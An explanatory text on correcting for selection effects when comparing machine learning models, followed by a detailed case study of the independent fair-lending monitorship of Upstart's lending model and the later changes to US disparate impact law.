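The reusable held-out set of Dwork and colleagues allows repeated attempts by limiting what the developer learns from each one. Suppose a lender treats the training and held-out figures as close if they differ by less than 4 points. If a candidate model has a gap of 5 points on the training data and 6 on the held-out data, the lender sees only the 5. If the gap is 3 points on the training data and 9 on the held-out data, the lender sees the 9 plus a small random error, which uses up one of a fixed number of such answers.

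The random noise makes each answer almost independent of any one person's record. Dwork and colleagues borrowed this from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing individuals' records. A developer who cannot detect individual records cannot fit a model to their quirks. The lender can therefore use earlier answers to design later models, which the stopping rule and a single safety test do not allow.

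The method gives the lender less precise results. In the example, the reported gap of 5 points could differ from the held-out gap by almost 4 points, before counting sampling error. A lower threshold would help only if the held-out set were large. If the standard error of the gap is 2 points, a threshold of 1 point would often be crossed by chance, and the lender would quickly use up its budget on models that had not overfitted. The method is better suited to accuracy measured on tens of thousands of people than to a gap that depends on a few hundred.

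### Correcting the interval for the winner

A lender that has already chosen and measured its model on the same people can correct the confidence interval instead. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the winner had a measured gap of 4.4 points and an average true gap of 8.9. An ordinary 95% interval, 4.4 ± 3.9 points, runs from 0.5 to 8.3 and excludes 8.9. The simplest correction widens the intervals until there is a 95% chance that all 100 contain their candidates' true gaps, so the winner's interval is reliable whichever candidate wins. If the candidates' errors are independent, that interval becomes 4.4 ± 6.9 points, or −2.5 to 11.3.

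Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed a more selective correction in *Inference on Winners*. They ask which true values could plausibly have produced the winner's measurement, given that it won. The answer depends on how close the candidates' measurements were. Suppose two candidates have independent errors of 2 points, and the winner has a measured gap of 5. If the other candidate measured 12, the choice was hardly in doubt, and the upper limit on the winner's true gap is about 9 points, almost the same as without any correction.

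If the other candidate measured 5.2, the upper limit rises to almost 80 points. The winner had to measure below 5.2 to win, so its low figure is very weak evidence of its true gap. Because so high a limit is useless, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid that never goes beyond a slightly wider version of the simple interval. Here, the hybrid would keep the upper limit to about 11 points.

When a lender retrains the same model with different random seeds, the resulting models usually have similar scores. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, adjust the margin according to how many candidates had a realistic chance of winning. If only five of the lender's 100 did, the margin would be closer to the 5.1 points needed for five candidates than to the 6.9 needed for 100. Their method also works when the candidates' errors are correlated in unknown ways,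 as they are when the lender scores every model on the same applicants.

Neither correction requires the lender to split its held-out data, so both can be attractive when one group is too small to divide. But both need a complete list of the candidate models and assume that the lender trained none of them on people in the held-out data. A lender that leaves discarded models off the list, or builds each new model on what it learned from the last, will get an interval that is too narrow.

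## The dispute over a fairer version of Upstart's lending model

Auerbach and colleagues count an alternative model as an improvement only if it is more accurate for both groups. When a law firm searched for a fairer version of Upstart's lending model, the best candidate it was willing to support had a slightly higher measured error than the model in use. The parties never agreed whether that difference mattered.

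Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data led to higher charges for people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, then negotiated with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation.

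The result was the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), signed that December. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the law firm Relman Colfax to test its model as an independent monitor. Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, including any less discriminatory alternative that maintained the model's predictiveness. If Upstart refused, the two organisations could then sue it for discrimination, but no party could sue to enforce the agreement. The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's results on any specific test, which is why many figures in this case are secret.

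Upstart had changed its model before testing began. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports with that title, explains that Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. Upstart instead grouped them by graduates' incomes, which it adjusted so that minority-serving colleges and other colleges counted equally on average. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so nobody outside Upstart knows how much difference these changes made.

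### Approval disparities without an obvious proxy

Upstart did not record applicants' race, so the monitor estimated it from their surnames and addresses. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being White counted as half a person in each group.

The monitor measured approval disparity by dividing a group's approval rate by the comparison group's, and searched for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90. (The earlier lender, with approval rates of 35% and 25%, has a ratio of 0.71.) In its second report (November 2021), Relman Colfax found that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Differences in interest rates were too small to trigger a search for any group. In its third report (September 2022), the firm found that the ratio for Black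 applicants was again below 0.90 in later data, up to early 2022. The exact ratios are not public.

The monitor also checked whether any input was a close proxy for race, meaning that the input helped the model mostly by revealing an applicant's race. It tried to predict race and national origin from all of Upstart's inputs, and found that no single input stood out. It scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Guessing from the groups' shares of the population scored 0.434, a logistic regression 0.495 and a random forest 0.480.

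Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race, but it could not rule them out, because a machine learning model can combine inputs that are harmless on their own into a proxy for race. Errors in the estimated race labels could also have made the inputs look less predictive of race than they were. In later tests, the inputs were good predictors of whether someone was 62 or older, but the relevant ones also helped the model within each age group, so they were not merely proxies for age.

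### How the monitor searched for alternatives

The monitor looked for inputs that Upstart could drop. It used an optimisation program to try many combinations of inputs, tuned the model's settings, retrained it, and measured each version's accuracy and disparity. It also ruled out any version that created a new disparity for another group or significantly worsened an existing one.

The formula used to measure accuracy combines errors in predicting default with errors in predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest. Upstart kept the formula secret. Its units are called error points here, and lower is better.

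According to the second report, the monitor, Relman Colfax, measured both accuracy and disparity on out-of-sample data from the most recent year. For the final candidates, it calculated approval ratios on 100,000 random applicants from the first quarter of 2021 and measured accuracy by cross-validation on past borrowers. It did not state how many candidates it compared, or whether it had also used the 100,000 applicants to guide the search. If it had, the reported reduction in disparity was somewhat too large.

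With that many applicants, the selection effect was probably small. If 10,000 of them were Black and any two candidate models gave different decisions for 5% of these applicants, the best of 100 models with equal true disparity would show an approval rate for Black applicants about 0.4 percentage points too high. The overstatement could be larger with an optimisation program that learns from earlier results. The monitor used a bootstrap and found the improvements statistically significant, but bootstrapping only the selected model does not correct for the selection.

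Two candidates received a full analysis, and the table compares them with Upstart's existing model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 error points higher | 15.3 error points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, figure secret | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
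| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |
| Prediction of default (F1) | Same | Lower, mainly for riskier applicants |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised Upstart's direct revenue while lowering its partners' profits. However, the profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and therefore that any differing prediction is wrong. This makes them a poor guide to which model predicts better. All three models predicted too many defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018, and Model 4 overpredicted them the least.

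### An allowance for uncertainty

To decide whether 4.8 error points mattered, the monitor estimated how much the existing model's own accuracy might vary. Upstart measured accuracy by cross-validation. From five parts of the data, called folds, the monitor calculated the standard error of the average as

standard error = (standard deviation of the folds' errors) / √5

and got 10 error points. Single folds must therefore have varied by about 22 points. The monitor concluded that the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure with 68% probability, and within 20 points with 95% probability.

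Relman Colfax chose the narrower range. An alternative counted as comparable if its average error was no more than 10 points above the existing model's. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not. Relman Colfax reasoned that Upstart had accepted performance anywhere in this range when it decided to use the existing model, so the company had little basis to object to an alternative likely to perform within it.

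Upstart normally used at least 15 folds, which would have reduced the allowance to about 5 points. Model 2 would still have passed, but the monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow because the extra folds came from splitting the same borrowers again.

Upstart had updated its model by the time the analysis was complete, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future updates.

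### The impasse

Upstart rejected this recommendation, though it adopted nearly all of the monitor's others, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. According to Relman Colfax's final report (March 2024), Upstart argued that the right quantity was the difference between the two models' errors on the same borrowers, together with the uncertainty in that difference.

The statistical point is sound, because when two models are scored on the same people, the error they share cancels in the difference between their scores. Suppose each model's average has a standard error of 10 points and the two errors have a correlation of 0.98. The standard error of the difference is then 10 × √(2 × 0.02), or 2 points, and a deficit of 4.8 points is clearly more than chance. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points, and the same deficit could easily be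 chance. The reports do not give the real figure.

The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. It pointed out that some lenders tolerate a 5% drop in their accuracy measure when looking for fairer models. It also relied on the official commentary to the federal lending rule, under which the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Courts had accepted a similar idea in employment cases, allowing employers to treat test scores within a narrow band as equal.

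Upstart had a reason to care about small losses in accuracy, because its business depends on banks and investors who expect accurate predictions. It typically updates its model for an improvement of as little as one error point. The 10-point range describes chance variation around an average, and a lender can accept that variation without accepting a worse average. If a recession raised both models' errors by 10 points, Model 2 could still be 4.8 points behind.

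The monitor's best evidence came from a test on later loans. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less disparate alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, the gap was only 0.4 points, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the data.

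If that held for Upstart's full model, the loss of accuracy would hardly matter in practice. But the monitor had chosen which inputs to drop using all loans up to early 2021, including the loans in this test, and this may have favoured the alternative. The monitor acknowledged the problem and said that using only the earlier loans to choose inputs would have left too little data. It published no standard error for the 0.4 points.

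Model 2's identical F1 score for predicting default is also less conclusive than it looks. F1 depends on which borrowers a model classes as likely to default, so it can stay the same when the probabilities that determine interest rates change. The score doesn't account for early repayment either.

Stephen Hayes, speaking for the monitor, argued in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that lenders are "probably kidding" themselves if they think a half-percent difference in a development metric decides whether they make a profit. Nat Hoopes of Upstart answered that bank regulators had given no sign that they would accept less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the subprime mortgage crisis.

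Relman Colfax conceded that a court might require an alternative's measured performance to equal the existing model's, regardless of uncertainty. It warned that under such a rule lenders would rarely if ever adopt fairer models, and testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart's position was slightly less strict because it allowed for uncertainty in the difference in performance.

### Testing the two standards

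Requiring an alternative to measure at least as accurate as the existing model would rule out many good alternatives. If the two are truly equally accurate, chance decides which one measures better, and the alternative fails about half the time. Collecting more data would not change this, because one of the two would still nearly always come out slightly ahead.

The monitor's rule has the opposite weakness, because the permitted loss grows as the data become scarcer. With a quarter as many borrowers, the standard error would be about 20 points instead of 10. Model 4 would then count as comparable, although its estimated cost in profit is more than three times Model 2's. A lender with a very large amount of data would be allowed almost no loss, so the rule would again require what is effectively an exact match. Neither limit has much to do with how large a loss the business can bear.

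Losses can also accumulate. If a lender replaces its model four times and each new model is 8 points worse than the one before, every replacement passes, but the last model is 32 points worse than the original. Upstart's own updates to improve accuracy might offset this. A safer rule would compare every alternative with the same reference model.

Upstart's paired comparison measures the loss more precisely, but it still needs a rule for how much loss is acceptable. If an alternative passed whenever it was not significantly worse, one with a large loss could again pass on a small data set.

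One solution is to set a margin beforehand, on business grounds, for the largest acceptable loss and require evidence that the true loss is smaller. Auerbach and colleagues' test already lets an auditor set such a margin. With a margin of 10 error points, Model 2 would pass at the 5% level if the standard error of the paired difference was below about 3.2 points. With a margin of 5, it would almost certainly fail, because its measured loss was 4.8. The two sides would still have to agree on the margin, but that dispute would be about money rather than the number of folds.

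### The existing model's accuracy may be inflated

Both standards use the existing model's measured accuracy as the benchmark, but that model was itself selected in an earlier comparison. When Upstart considers an update, it retrains the current model on the newest data, scores it and the candidate on the same folds, and generally switches if the candidate is significantly more accurate. Part of the selected inputs and settings' lead probably came from chance patterns among the borrowers used to compare them, and retraining the model on the same borrowers does not remove that advantage.

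If the monitor compared the existing model with alternatives on the same borrowers used to select it, the selection effect would make every alternative look worse by comparison. Suppose Upstart had picked the best of 20 equally accurate candidates, and each measurement had an independent error of 2 points. On average, the winner's error would look 3.7 points lower than it really was, and a new alternative of the same quality would appear 3.7 points worse. Under an exact-match rule, that alternative would pass one time in 21, since each of the 21 models is equally likely to have the best score.

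The reports do not say whether the alternatives were judged on the same borrowers Upstart had used to choose its model. The two groups probably overlapped heavily, because Upstart trained its model on its entire borrower population. The size of the effect is unknown, and with so many borrowers it may have been much less than 3.7 points. The alternatives' figures may also be too favourable, because the monitor picked them from many candidates partly for their accuracy.

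Scoring both models on new loans would remove both biases, but not the selective labels problem. The monitor noted that this problem also affected its own analysis, because Upstart's records covered only people whom earlier versions of the model had approved.

### Upstart's own proposals

Upstart proposed a different way to find fairer models, called adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. The company said this could bring substantial improvement without the loss of accuracy it objected to. Because of the impasse and the end of the monitorship, Relman Colfax did not validate the method. Upstart planned to use it for disparate impact only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost, and would normally use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. Relman Colfax recommended using the new method whenever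 the ratio fell below 0.90, if it worked.

In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Hoopes said Upstart's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Outsiders cannot check this because no approval ratios or accuracy figures have been published. Upstart also says it approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional lending model would, but that figure does not show whether a fairer version of Upstart's own model was available.

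Upstart's other proposal was a special purpose credit program, a type of lending that federal law allows for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered lower interest rates to applicants identified by their census tract, if Upstart's lending partners chose to take part. The monitor and the two organisations decided they could not collaborate on or endorse the program, and took no public position on its merits. The program would have changed some borrowers' interest rates, but the question of which model Upstart should use would have remained open.

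### US lending law since 2025

The monitor based its standard on how it expected courts to apply federal lending law, but federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 required agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B that November and published the final rule on April 22, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims, and it replaces the commentary on the effects test, which the monitor had relied on.

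Before the rule took effect in July, the Bureau told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programs run by for-profit lenders, so Upstart's proposal would now face more obstacles.

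The courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. The Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement, represents the plaintiffs in the October 2026 lawsuit against the rule, as Rouzer reported. The lawsuit is the second of its kind, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Disparate impact claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Bureau's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains.

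State laws are unaffected. New Jersey, whose rules the mortgage industry is challenging, is the clearest example of a state that still expects lenders to consider alternatives. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also lists California and Massachusetts among the states with strict anti-discrimination rules, but such rules do not necessarily require a lender to search for a fairer model. A lender that uses one model nationwide may still need to search for alternatives because of its New Jersey applicants.
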